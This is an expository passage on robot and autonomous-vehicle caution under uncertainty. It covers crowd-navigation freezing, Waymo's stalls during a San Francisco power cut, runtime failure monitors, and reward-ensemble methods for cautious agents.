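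Trautman argues that the size of the uncertainty has little to do with freezing. Suppose five people cross the hall side by side, and the robot knows exactly where each of them will walk if it stays out of their way. They leave six gaps of about 0.58 metres, but the robot is 0.7 metres wide. A planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no way through, even though its predictions contain no uncertainty. In a real crowd, two neighbours might each move 10 centimetres aside to let the robot pass, but the planner won't send the robot towards them unless it allows for that possibility.

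Trautman's remedy is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. In Trautman and Patel's version, the probability of a set of paths is proportional to

$$p(f_R \mid z)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\psi(f_R, f_i)\,p(f_i \mid z)$$

where $f_R$ is the robot's path, $f_i$ is the path of person $i$, and $z$ is what the robot has observed so far. The term $\psi$ is near 0 if two paths collide and near 1 if they stay well apart. The planner searches for the most probable set of paths, carries out the robot's first step and then searches again. Without $\psi$, it would predict the people's paths first and look for whatever space was left.

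The joint model also gives the spread of a prediction a different meaning. In the first example, a wide spread enlarged the area to avoid. Trautman and Patel treat spread as flexibility, a measure of how far a person is willing to depart from their intended path, so a wide spread can open a route. This interpretation can be wrong, because someone looking at a phone may be hard to predict and still not move aside.

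Trautman tested the approach over 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, his most developed cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. It predicted a relevant quantity, the positions of people it might hit, without accounting for how they would respond to the robot. Trautman and Patel recall that it also halted frequently, so its extra stops did not make it safer.

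A planner that relies too much on people's cooperation can also be dangerous. One of Trautman and Patel's cooperative planners had no collisions in a simulated crowd, but was unsafe in 17 per cent of runs with recorded movements of real pedestrians. A planner trained by reinforcement learning showed the same contrast. Trautman and Patel attribute this to the simulated people, who gave way too easily. Recordings have the opposite fault, because the people in them can't react to the robot at all. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) raises a separate concern, that a hand-written interaction term may produce paths unlike those people take.

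Robots can avoid some freezing without any help from pedestrians. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) have the robot predict which people are about to close in on it, draw a zone around their future positions and steer away before entering it. They report over 80 per cent less freezing than with earlier methods in difficult scenes. They aimed to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre, and accept that in denser crowds it is hard to eliminate without human cooperation.

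### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Mijares Torres (2025) described in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* how driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of rides. Videos showed several standing in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

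Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first asks a person for confirmation. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of a major power failure, but that the outage caused a spike in these requests. The requests became backlogged, and delayed answers added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also described the confirmation checks, citing Waymo's statement.

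Waymo's executives gave more detail when city supervisors later questioned them. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions waiting for human commands. That is less than 1 per cent of the number of dark junctions the cars crossed, although some cases may have gone unreported. Waymo said that about 70 dispatchers are available at a time for its whole fleet, and that demand overwhelmed the system that night.

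This can happen suddenly once requests arrive faster than dispatchers can answer them. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 dispatchers could answer 140 a minute. They would keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 180 the backlog would grow by 40 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait almost three minutes. The earlier calculation assumed that features become unfamiliar independently, but one power cut can prompt many cars to ask for help at once. A low request rate on an average day is therefore a poor guide to how many people the operator needs on the worst day.

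CBS News also reported that the outage disabled mobile data connections, so cars lost contact with Waymo. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told the broadcaster that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed the regulators who required one. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately, much as planning a path through a crowd is difficult when the planner predicts each person's path independently.

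The stops also affected people outside the cars. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text message from the mayor telling Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. A stationary car can therefore be a hazard, even if its software accounts only for the danger of a collision.

Waymo did not explain what makes a car request confirmation, so the case is not evidence that a novelty detector failed. It does show how a cautious response can stall a fleet when cars must wait for answers from a limited number of people before resuming. Waymo has since said it is giving its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (July 2026) reported that the mayor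 wanted statewide standards after Waymo cars stalled during the Fourth of July celebrations. Those stalls may have had a different cause.

### When frequent caution is worth the cost

A general alarm still makes sense where a mistake would be irreversible and stops are rare. If a robot arm in a fenced-off cell pauses once a week for an unfamiliar part, a technician can check it in a minute. Without the pause, the arm might crush something irreplaceable. A missed hazard can also have serious consequences for driverless taxis. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that in 2023 a taxi run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations.

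Waymo defends its original checks on similar grounds. It introduced them as a precaution when it began operating, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. During the December outage it also suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park so they wouldn't obstruct emergency vehicles. A car stopped in a junction is more likely to block a fire engine than one parked at the kerb.

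Howard likewise accepts that hesitation is sensible when an unknown area contains a credible threat, or when the agent does not know enough to proceed safely. His example is a cat that pauses at the door of a new room to sniff and listen. The pause becomes a problem if the cat keeps circling the doorway without learning anything new.

A general alarm also has an advantage over one tied to a specific danger, because its designer doesn't have to foresee what will go wrong. A robot that monitors only its predicted time to collision may keep driving with a cracked lens if all its models misread the distorted image in the same way. An alarm for unfamiliar images could catch the fault, but it might also stop the robot under the next black ceiling.

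## Limiting the alarm to predictions the task depends on

A robot that sees a black ceiling for the first time needs to check whether the unfamiliar image affects any prediction its task depends on. McAllister and colleagues replace the image with several familiar images it could correspond to. If these all lead to the same prediction about a collision, the robot drives on.

### Replacing a strange image with familiar ones

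The method uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a range of possible codes instead of a single one. It trains on ordinary images and then handles a new image $x^*$ in four steps:

1. The encoder turns $x^*$ into a probability distribution over codes $z$.
2. The robot draws several codes and decodes each into an image $x$. The decoder has only ever learned to rebuild training images, so the results look like scenes from training.
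3. A collision predictor takes each image, together with the planned steering actions $A$, and predicts the time to collision. Its weights $w$ also vary between draws, for example because each draw uses a different member of an ensemble.
4. After 100 draws, the mean and standard deviation of the predictions become the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in the rule for calling a person.

In symbols, the robot approximates

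$$p(y \mid x^*, A) = \iiint p(y \mid x, A, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, p(x \mid z)\, p(z \mid x^*)\; dw\, dx\, dz$$

where $y$ is the predicted outcome and $\mathcal{D}$ the training data. The variance of the predictions then has two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{Var}_w(\hat{y})\right] + \operatorname{Var}_x\left(\mathbb{E}_w[\hat{y}]\right)$$

The first part is ordinary ensemble variance, averaged over the familiar images. The second is large when different familiar images lead to different predictions.

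Suppose the robot decodes five images for the black ceiling. No training image had a black ceiling, so the decoder produces images of the same clear corridor with a white or cream ceiling. The predicted times might be 6.0, 5.9, 6.1, 6.0 and 6.0 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.06. For the traffic cone, three of the images might show a bin and two an empty floor, with predictions of 1, 1, 1, 6 and 6 seconds. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2.45, so with $\beta = 1.5$ the rule gives −0.7 and the robot calls for help. If the ensemble had been given the image of the cone directly, its members might have agreed that the way was clear, but they have learned to predict short times for images that show a bin.

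McAllister and colleagues explain that a car that matched a foreign traffic sign only to its closest familiar counterpart would probably crash if that counterpart meant "go" and the sign meant "stop". Sampling several familiar counterparts gives the car a chance to detect that the sign is ambiguous.

The encoder is the weak point, since it was also trained only on familiar images. McAllister and colleagues expect the code to filter out features that varied little in training, which is why the colour of the ceiling disappears. The code could also filter out a cone, and if all five images then showed an empty floor, the spread would be small and the robot would drive into the cone.

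### Crashes avoided and time spent driving alone

McAllister and colleagues trained the method on 53,018 short stretches of driving by a remote-controlled car in one building and tested it on 29,138 from another, where the corridors had different widths, floors and walls. They assumed that a person would always prevent the crash when called. Each method has a caution setting, so they could compare methods at the same level of autonomy, the share of time that the car drives without help. The table gives the percentage of crashes averted.

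| Signal for calling a person | 50% autonomy | 70% autonomy | 90% autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the image | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| Collision prediction, one network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| Collision prediction, one network, plus novelty | 81.3 | 62.0 | 7.6 |
| Collision prediction, ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Collision prediction, ensemble, with familiar images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

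The novelty score, which came from the autoencoder's estimate of how probable the image was, did worse than chance. A car that called for help at random half the time would avert roughly half its crashes, but the car using the novelty score averted less than a quarter. One possible reason is that a plain wall, which an autoencoder reconstructs easily, fills the camera's view just before many crashes. Adding the novelty score to a collision predictor also made the predictor worse at every level of autonomy.

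Most of the improvement came from predicting collisions. A single network with no estimate of its own uncertainty averted 85.3 per cent of crashes at 50 per cent autonomy. Using an ensemble added about four percentage points, and translating images into familiar ones added about two more. At 90 per cent autonomy, the translation reduced the share of crashes the ensemble averted by about one point. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for tying the alarm to collisions but weak evidence for translating images. McAllister and colleagues counted only collisions, so the experiment provides no evidence about other harms.

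### Testing for a drop in performance

Farid and colleagues detect changes in the environment from a policy's cost, without using the image. They train a policy with a guaranteed limit on its average cost, then check whether the cost in new environments exceeds that limit. If it does, the new environments probably differ from the training ones in a way that affects the policy's performance.

The limit comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds how much worse a learned rule can do on new cases than on its training cases. With costs between 0 and 1 and $m$ training environments, it is

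$$\overline{C} = C_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln\left(2\sqrt{m}\,/\,(\delta/2)^3\right)}{2m}}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ is the average training cost and $D$ measures how far training moved the policy from its starting point. The bound holds with probability $1 - \delta$. More environments make it tighter, while a large $D$ makes it looser, because a policy that changed a lot may have fitted itself to accidents of the training set.

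After $n$ trials in new environments with an average cost of $C_{\text{test}}$ above the limit, the robot computes

$$p \leq \exp\left(-2n\,(C_{\text{test}} - \overline{C})^2\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of seeing costs at least this high if the new environments were no harder than the old ones. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to lift mugs in simulation. A successful lift had a cost of 0 and a failure had a cost of 1, with the limit set at 0.1. After one failure with a new kind of object, $p$ is 0.20, so the failure could easily be bad luck. After two failures in a row, $p$ is 0.04, below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

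When Farid and colleagues gave a real robot arm bowls instead of mugs, the test detected the change after three attempts, compared with four in simulation. They also placed mugs over wider and wider areas of the table, and the real arm's test detected the change when the area reached half a metre across.

A second experiment used a drone that flew between obstacles. The drone's policy received only a depth image, which does not show wind, yet the test detected wind from a fan, at up to about 5 metres a second, because the drone flew closer to the obstacles. A monitor that checked only the policy's inputs or outputs would have had little evidence of the wind. The test was less decisive when the gaps between obstacles became narrower. After ten flights, it gave at least 81 per cent confidence that something relevant had changed, short of the 95 per cent required.

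Farid and colleagues also simulated environments with four obstacles in random positions, a change that made almost no difference to the drone's performance. Their test raised an alarm on 0.1 per cent of the sets of environments. Two standard detectors, which look for low confidence in the policy's output, raised one on 98.6 and 100 per cent.

The drawback of this reliability is that the robot has to do badly before it can detect a problem. That is acceptable if it drops a bowl but not if it hits a pedestrian. The drone's cost rises as it approaches an obstacle, so near misses can reveal a problem without a crash, but a designer can't always find such a warning sign. Farid and colleagues suggest applying the test to predicted costs instead, which would give an earlier warning but would again depend on a predictor that may fail in unfamiliar places.

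### Defining novelty by its effect on the task

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate three questions that a novelty score runs together: whether the world has changed, whether the agent's observations have changed, and whether the agent recognises the change. They then score the agent's action by its regret:

$$R(w, a) = \ell(w, a) - \ell(w, a^*)$$

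where $w$ is the state of the world, $a$ the agent's action, $a^*$ the best action and $\ell$ the loss. A "managed" novelty is a change in the world that causes almost no regret.

They illustrate this with CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent planned with a fixed model of the physics. When they changed the strength of its pushes, it predicted the next state less accurately but, within broad limits, balanced the pole just as well. A steady sideways force on the cart worsened both its predictions and its performance. A gate that stopped the agent for large prediction errors would therefore have stopped it in both cases, although the agent needed help only with the sideways force.

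Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, count something as novel if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. They sort novelties into four types by their effect on the agent's plan. They test the agent in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, where it gathers materials to make a pogo stick. A supplier it has never met may hold an ingredient it can't get elsewhere, offer a quicker way to finish, or make no difference. The same four types apply to a robot crossing a building.

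| Type of novelty | Effect on the plan | Example for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | No plan works until the agent learns about it | Every door has a new kind of handle |
| Obstructive | One of the agent's actions fails | A cone blocks the corridor |
| Beneficial | A shorter plan becomes possible | A new door opens onto a short cut |
| Nuisance | The plan neither needs it nor suffers from it | The ceiling is black |

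Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" differently, to mean a change where the regret computed from the full state of the world disagrees with the regret computed from what the agent can observe. They would call the black ceiling a managed novelty.

Goel and colleagues recommend that an agent with a task explore a novelty mainly when it threatens the task, because almost any scene contains too many new details to investigate. But the agent has to judge whether a novelty threatens the task before it knows what the novelty does. Boult and colleagues accept that regret can be assigned only afterwards. Their definitions therefore help researchers score a stopping rule, but the agent still needs a prediction to act on.

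### Monitors for current robot policies

Many robots now use large policies that learn by imitating people. A vision-language-action model, for instance, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. These policies often work in unfamiliar scenes, so an alarm triggered by novelty alone would interrupt them needlessly.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raises an alarm only if two signals stay high over a short period. One is the error of random network distillation, computed from the policy's encoding of the image instead of raw pixels. The other is the entropy of the actions the policy proposes when it samples many times from the same scene.

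They use entropy because variance can be misleading. Suppose a robot can pass a box on the left or the right, at positions −1 and +1, and its proposals are split equally between the two. The variance is 1, although every proposal is sensible. If the proposals were spread evenly over eight positions between −1 and +1, the variance would fall to about 0.33, even though some of them would hit the box. Entropy would correctly rise, from 1 bit to 3.

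Römer and colleagues report earlier and more accurate warnings than existing methods across five simulated and real environments. Requiring both signals can't cause more false alarms than either signal would alone, but it also can't catch more failures. If the policy is confident about a bad action in an unfamiliar scene, the alarm doesn't go off. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also pairs a novelty score with a second detector, and reports that the two caught different failures.

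Another approach is to monitor whether the robot is making progress on its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which checks whether successive plans are consistent and uses a vision-language model to answer questions about a video of the robot's progress. The second check is meant to catch cases where the robot moves smoothly and consistently towards the wrong result.

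Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found that they did not need a separate model to estimate progress. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, to read the fraction of the task remaining from a vision-language-action model called $\pi_{0.5}$. The alarm compares this reading $\hat{\tau}$ with the fraction that should remain after $t$ seconds of a task that usually takes $T$:

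$$V(t) = \hat{\tau} - \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

Ten seconds into a 20-second task, half of the task should remain. If the probe reads 0.8 instead of 0.5, $V$ is 0.3, and the alarm sounds if $V$ exceeds the threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then disturbed the camera images with noise, blur, colour shifts or an obstruction, and measured how well different monitors separated disturbed runs from normal ones. The scores below are AUROCs for whole runs. *SAFE* (2025) introduced the monitor in the last row, which learns from labelled examples of success and failure.

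| Monitor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 0.910 | 0.851 | 0.960 |
| Distance from training features | 0.775 | 0.719 | not tested |
| Autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.778 | not tested |
| SAFE, best version | 0.904 | 0.917 | 0.894 |

Over whole runs, the progress monitor beat both novelty scores even though it had trained on no disturbed runs. From moment to moment, it did worse than the distance from training features, which scored 0.986 on familiar tasks and 0.859 on new ones, compared with 0.796 and 0.833 for progress. Novelty may lose this lead over a whole run because a normal run offers many chances for a brief false alarm, while a stall takes time to show.

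The progress signal also barely responds to changes in the instruction, which is a serious weakness. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction from one fruit to another, the probe they used for the alarm gave almost the same reading. In a separate test, the policy ignored the changed instruction in all ten attempts and reached for the original fruit. The monitor would probably have shown steady progress on the wrong task. The researchers retrained a probe to respond to the instruction, and it did, but it tracked progress much less accurately. Its $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.95 to 0.33. All the alarm tests used one model in simulation. The measure of progress actually tracks time, so a slow but successful robot may look stuck.

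*SAFECAST* (2026) reports that SAFE-type monitors, which learn from failures, can warn late or not at all when the scene or the wording of the instruction differs from the conditions used to set their thresholds. Training on altered scenes and instructions made the warnings more reliable.

### Hazards that nobody named

All these methods require someone to choose what the alarm covers, and that choice may leave out whatever ends up causing harm. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task, because a new state of the world may affect the task unpredictably. Goel and colleagues similarly argue that designers can't anticipate every novelty in an open world.

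*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flying taxi that checks how well its cameras have located a rooftop landing pad. The cameras may locate the pad perfectly while the building is on fire. More data about landing pads would not help, because the taxi's uncertainty about the pad's location is already low, and that uncertainty doesn't measure whether it is safe to land.

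Part of the answer is to specify which outcomes to monitor instead of which causes. The drone's monitor was not designed to detect wind, but it measured distance to obstacles, and wind pushed the drone towards them. Such a monitor covers any cause that affects the outcome it measures. It would not cover the fire, since a drone can land on a burning roof without touching an obstacle.

Measuring success at the task can also miss damage. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the kitchen may still arrive on time. Goel and colleagues' scheme would class the vase as a nuisance, because it is not needed for the plan and does not interfere with it, and a progress monitor would show nothing unusual. To protect the vase, the designer has to penalize damage, which requires foreseeing that the robot might damage things, even if the designer doesn't foresee this particular vase.

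General novelty alarms don't reliably catch what the specific ones miss, which weakens the objection. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested several monitors on 15 unsafe trajectories planned by a driving model. A monitor with written safety rules flagged four, and so did one that checked the time gap to the vehicle ahead. Of two versions of a novelty monitor based on autoencoders, one flagged one trajectory and the other flagged two. A novelty monitor can miss a dangerous trajectory when the road looks ordinary. Fifteen cases are too few to rank the monitors precisely, but each of these four monitors missed most of the unsafe trajectories.

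### A cheap look before a stop

A designer can keep the general alarm but give it less power. Novelty then triggers only a closer look, and the robot stops if the look reveals a hazard or if a specific monitor, such as one for collisions, raises its own alarm:

$$\text{stop} = \text{specific alarm} \;\lor\; (\text{novelty} \land \text{hazard confirmed})$$

This example uses invented figures and assumes that errors are independent. In harmless scenes, the specific monitor raises an alarm in 1 per cent of cases and the novelty detector in 40 per cent, and a closer look wrongly confirms a hazard in 5 per cent of the scenes examined. The robot therefore takes a closer look in 40 per cent of harmless scenes but stops in only 3 per cent. When there is a real hazard, the specific monitor catches it in 50 per cent of cases and the novelty detector in 90 per cent, and a closer look confirms 80 per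 cent of the hazards examined. Together, the two detectors and the closer look catch 86 per cent of hazards.

The result depends heavily on the novelty detector, because the robot never takes a closer look at a hazard that seems familiar. If the detector caught only two hazards in 15, as the better autoencoder in *Drive the Thoughts* did, the total would fall to 55 per cent, little better than the specific monitor alone.

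Sinha and colleagues built a system along these lines. A small language model converts a description of each scene into a list of numbers, and the robot compares this list with those from earlier, uneventful operation. If none is similar, a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and either lets the robot continue or chooses a recovery plan, such as landing in a field. The comparison runs 20 times a second on a computer small enough for the robot to carry. They report that this is 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet, which implies that each GPT-4 query takes about 18 seconds.

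The robot has to stay safe during those seconds. As soon as it detects an anomaly, its planner allows only movements that keep every recovery plan available until the latest time the answer could arrive. A drone on its way to a roof would have to stay within reach of both the roof and the field, so it might have to slow down or hover. The look disrupts the task less than a full stop, but still disrupts it somewhat, and it works only if the robot has a safe way to wait.

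Sinha and colleagues tested the system on simulated and real drones and on simulated recreations of driving failures. They report that the fast comparison detected anomalies better than step-by-step reasoning by GPT models. This supports using the fast comparison to decide when to look, but gives less reason to trust the slow model's judgment. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) found that models asked on the spot whether a scene was safe were inaccurate and more than 50 times slower than the paper's own method.

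Newer models have not removed the delay. The monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) predicts what a car should do in a scene, then compares this with what the car did. It caught 84 of 110 anomalies and wrongly flagged 16 of 125 normal clips, even though it was given the moment to examine in each clip. Its median response time was 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 650 metres in that time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a robot's diagnosis can come after the collision it was meant to prevent.

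Narrower checks are faster, but they bring back the risk of leaving something out. The survey describes one such monitor, which learns how the robot and the objects relevant to its task normally move, and responds in under a tenth of a second. *Drive the Thoughts* reports another, a language model that compares a car's stated reasoning with its planned path more than ten times a second.

A slow check is easier to accommodate at sea. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes an anomaly detector for an autonomous vessel that runs about once every one or two seconds. When it finds an anomaly, the vessel begins a safe manoeuvre and continues it until a person takes over. In a small test, the detector caught every anomaly and raised false alarms on about 4 per cent of normal images. The hazards were edited into photographs, so the test does not show how the detector would respond to a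 real hazard that barely changes the scene, such as a rope floating just below the surface.

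## Modelling uncertainty about rewards and returns

The flying taxi could miss the burning building because nobody had listed fire among the things to monitor. A reward function can shorten such lists because it scores everything the designer cares about in one number. An agent that is unsure of the reward for landing on a roof therefore has a reason to hold back, whether the problem is fire, ice or a crowd of people. But the agent has to get its reward function from experience or from its designer, and both may leave out burning roofs.

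### Many reward functions fit the same experience

Suppose a delivery robot loses 5 points whenever it knocks over a chair, and it now has to squeeze past a vase. Its experience fits three reward functions, which penalize knocking over anything, only furniture, or only chairs. All three predict the same rewards in every room the robot has visited, but only the first predicts a penalty for knocking over the vase. A single network learns one of these functions, and its output doesn't show that the others fit equally well.

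An ensemble of reward models keeps several. Here are five models' predictions for a known action, which the agent has tried many times, and for a new one:

| Model | Known action | New action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that uses the average prediction takes the new action, while a cautious agent that uses the lowest prediction takes the known one. The cautious agent does so because all five models make similar predictions for the known action, not because it has been told that the action is safe.

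If model 5 instead predicts −0.5 for the known action, that action's average prediction falls to 0.1 and its lowest to −0.5, so the new action wins under both rules. This can happen even if the known action earns 0.25 every time, because model 5 has not learned that. Choosing by the worst case therefore makes an agent cautious only if every model is confident about some safe alternative.

### Averaging the worst few predictions

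The lowest prediction comes from a single model, and in a large ensemble one model is likely to be badly wrong. A milder rule averages the $k$ lowest of $N$ predictions. In the example, it gives these scores:

| Predictions averaged | Known action | New action | Known action, if model 5 gives −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lowest 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Lowest 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
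| Lowest 4 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.06 |
| All 5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.1 |

In the original example, the agent chooses the known action unless it averages all five predictions. In the altered example, it never chooses the known action, so a milder rule does not make up for a model that is wrong about the safe action.

As $N$ grows, this average approaches the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. Each case here is a reward model that might be true, so the agent avoids uncertainty about which model is true but is indifferent to randomness in the outcomes.

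Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, used a version of this rule called k-of-N. They trained 2,000 reward models and improved the agent's policy over 100 rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward models from the ensemble.
2. Work out what the current policy would earn under each, and keep the $k$ models under which it earns least.
3. Average the rewards that those $k$ models predict for each action.
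4. Make the actions that would have beaten the current policy more likely.

Suppose the agent in the original example starts by choosing each action half the time. It would earn 0.625 under model 1, 0.575 under model 2 and 0.125 under each of the other three. If $k$ is 1, the method keeps one of those three. Under that model, the known action earns 0.25 and the new action earns nothing, so the agent shifts towards the known action.

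### Tests on digits, clothing and letters

In the first test, the agent learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It earned 1 for choosing the matching digit, 0 for choosing any other digit, and 0.25 for choosing an eleventh action, whatever the image. The researchers called this action asking for help, but it was one more numbered action for the agent to choose from. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters. No digit is the right answer to a picture of a boot, so asking for help is the only action with a dependable reward.

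A single network asked for help on fewer than 2 per cent of the clothing images, because it guessed a digit whenever its estimated reward for any of the ten digits exceeded 0.25. The most cautious setting tested by Mohammedalamen and colleagues used the worst of 20 models. When it planned for each image separately, the agent asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothing images and 68 per cent of the letters. A baseline that ignored uncertainty asked 46 times less often on the clothing and 69 times less often on the letters. The letters that the cautious agent did not ask about usually looked like digits, as o, s and z do. The journal version of *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) gives the same figures.

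With the same setting, the agent asked for help on only 29 per cent of the clothing and 6 per cent of the letters when it planned for all the images together. To see why, suppose model A predicts that guessing will earn 1 on the first of two boots and 0 on the second, and model B predicts the reverse. On either boot alone, guessing could earn 0, so it is better to ask for help, which earns 0.25. Over both boots, guessing earns an average of 0.5 under either model, so guessing is better. An agent that needs protection in its present situation therefore has to look for the models that predict the lowest reward in that situation, since a model that predicts a low reward for one boot may predict a high reward for the next.

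Caution also caused false stops. When planning for familiar digits one at a time, the most cautious agent asked for help on 2.83 per cent of them, according to the table in the journal version, although the figure in the text is below 2 per cent. It answered 0.30 per cent wrongly and 96.87 per cent correctly, compared with 0.59 and 99.39 per cent for an agent that averaged all its models. Roughly nine in ten of the extra requests therefore replaced an answer that would have been right.

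The reward for help works like a threshold, because it sets how good a guess must look before the agent risks it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues varied it and measured the same agent on familiar digits:

| Reward for help | Asked for help | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00% | 98.83% |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 96.87% |
| 0.5 | 7.63% | 92.37% |

At 0.5, the cautious agents asked for help on almost all the unfamiliar images, and at 0.1 they asked less often. The method works without a list of dangers, but someone still has to set the value of a request for help.

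### Caution without an obvious safe action

A novelty detector can detect that a boot is not a digit, but the designer must then specify how the agent responds. In a second test, Mohammedalamen and colleagues removed the help action and made the rewards depend on the digit. Choosing the digit $a$ earned $a + 1$ if it was right and lost $(a + 2)/9$ if it was wrong. A guess of 0 could gain 1 or lose 0.22, while a guess of 9 could gain 10 or lose 1.22. All ten guesses have the same average reward if each digit is equally likely. When shown clothing, the more cautious agents systematically guessed lower digits, which limited what they could lose.

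A third test brought back the help action and added a signal that showed whether help was available. Asking for help earned 0.05 if it was available and lost 1.22 if it wasn't. The cautious agents asked often when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked and chose low digits instead. A fixed rule of asking whenever a digit is unfamiliar couldn't do this, but the behaviour reduced accuracy. With help available, the most cautious agent got only 84 per cent of familiar digits right when it planned for each one separately, compared with 99 per cent for the agent that averaged its models.

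The method's weakness is that its models must agree about a safe action. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first test with some noise in the rewards and only 1 per cent of the digits (600 images). A more cautious setting no longer made the agent ask for help more often on unfamiliar images. The models had too little data to predict that asking for help gives a small, steady reward, as with model 5 in the altered example. With 10 per cent of the digits, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set. An agent built this way may therefore be least cautious when it has the least experience.

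It is not obvious that the models should agree about help on a boot, even after plenty of training on digits. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour small weights. If an action always earns 0.25, a network can set the weights for that action close to zero and put 0.25 in a constant term, which is the same for every image. In Zanger and colleagues' result for infinitely wide networks, however, the variance does not depend on the rewards, so the models would disagree about help as much as about any other action. The tests suggest that networks of ordinary size behave more as Mohammedalamen and colleagues expect, at least with enough data.

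None of these image tests includes harmless novelty like the black ceiling. An example would be a digit drawn in green ink, which is unfamiliar but still readable, so a good agent would read it without asking. Clothing and most letters can't sensibly be read as any of the ten digits, so asking was nearly always the better choice in these tests. The results show that reward ensembles can make an agent cautious, but they don't show whether the agent would also ignore harmless novelty.

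### A car that slows down

The driving test is closer to a choice between carrying on and stopping. A car on a small grid earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space it covers off the road, and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. Its top speed is three spaces a step, but it can see only two spaces ahead. Obstacles appeared only beside the road in training, but also on the road in the test.

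The reward models could learn either that all obstacles are bad or that only obstacles beside the road are bad, because both fit the training data. Suppose 3 out of 20 models learn the first and 17 learn the second, and the car is about to drive over an obstacle on the road. At speed 3, the car gains 3 for distance, but the 3 models that learned all obstacles are bad also subtract 6 for the collision. At speed 1, it gains 1 and those models subtract 2.

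| Speed | 17 models | 3 models | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 2.1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.7 | −1 |

Choosing a speed by the average prediction leads to driving at full speed, while choosing by the lowest prediction leads to driving slowly. Mohammedalamen and colleagues observed the same pattern. Their more cautious cars drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, while the cars that ignored uncertainty drove at full speed almost all the time.

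Uncertainty about the reward was concentrated on the obstacles, where it could change the car's speed. The obstacles had moved, but empty stretches of road looked the same as in training, so there was no new reason for the models' predictions to differ there. The cautious cars therefore did not have to treat the whole road as dangerous.

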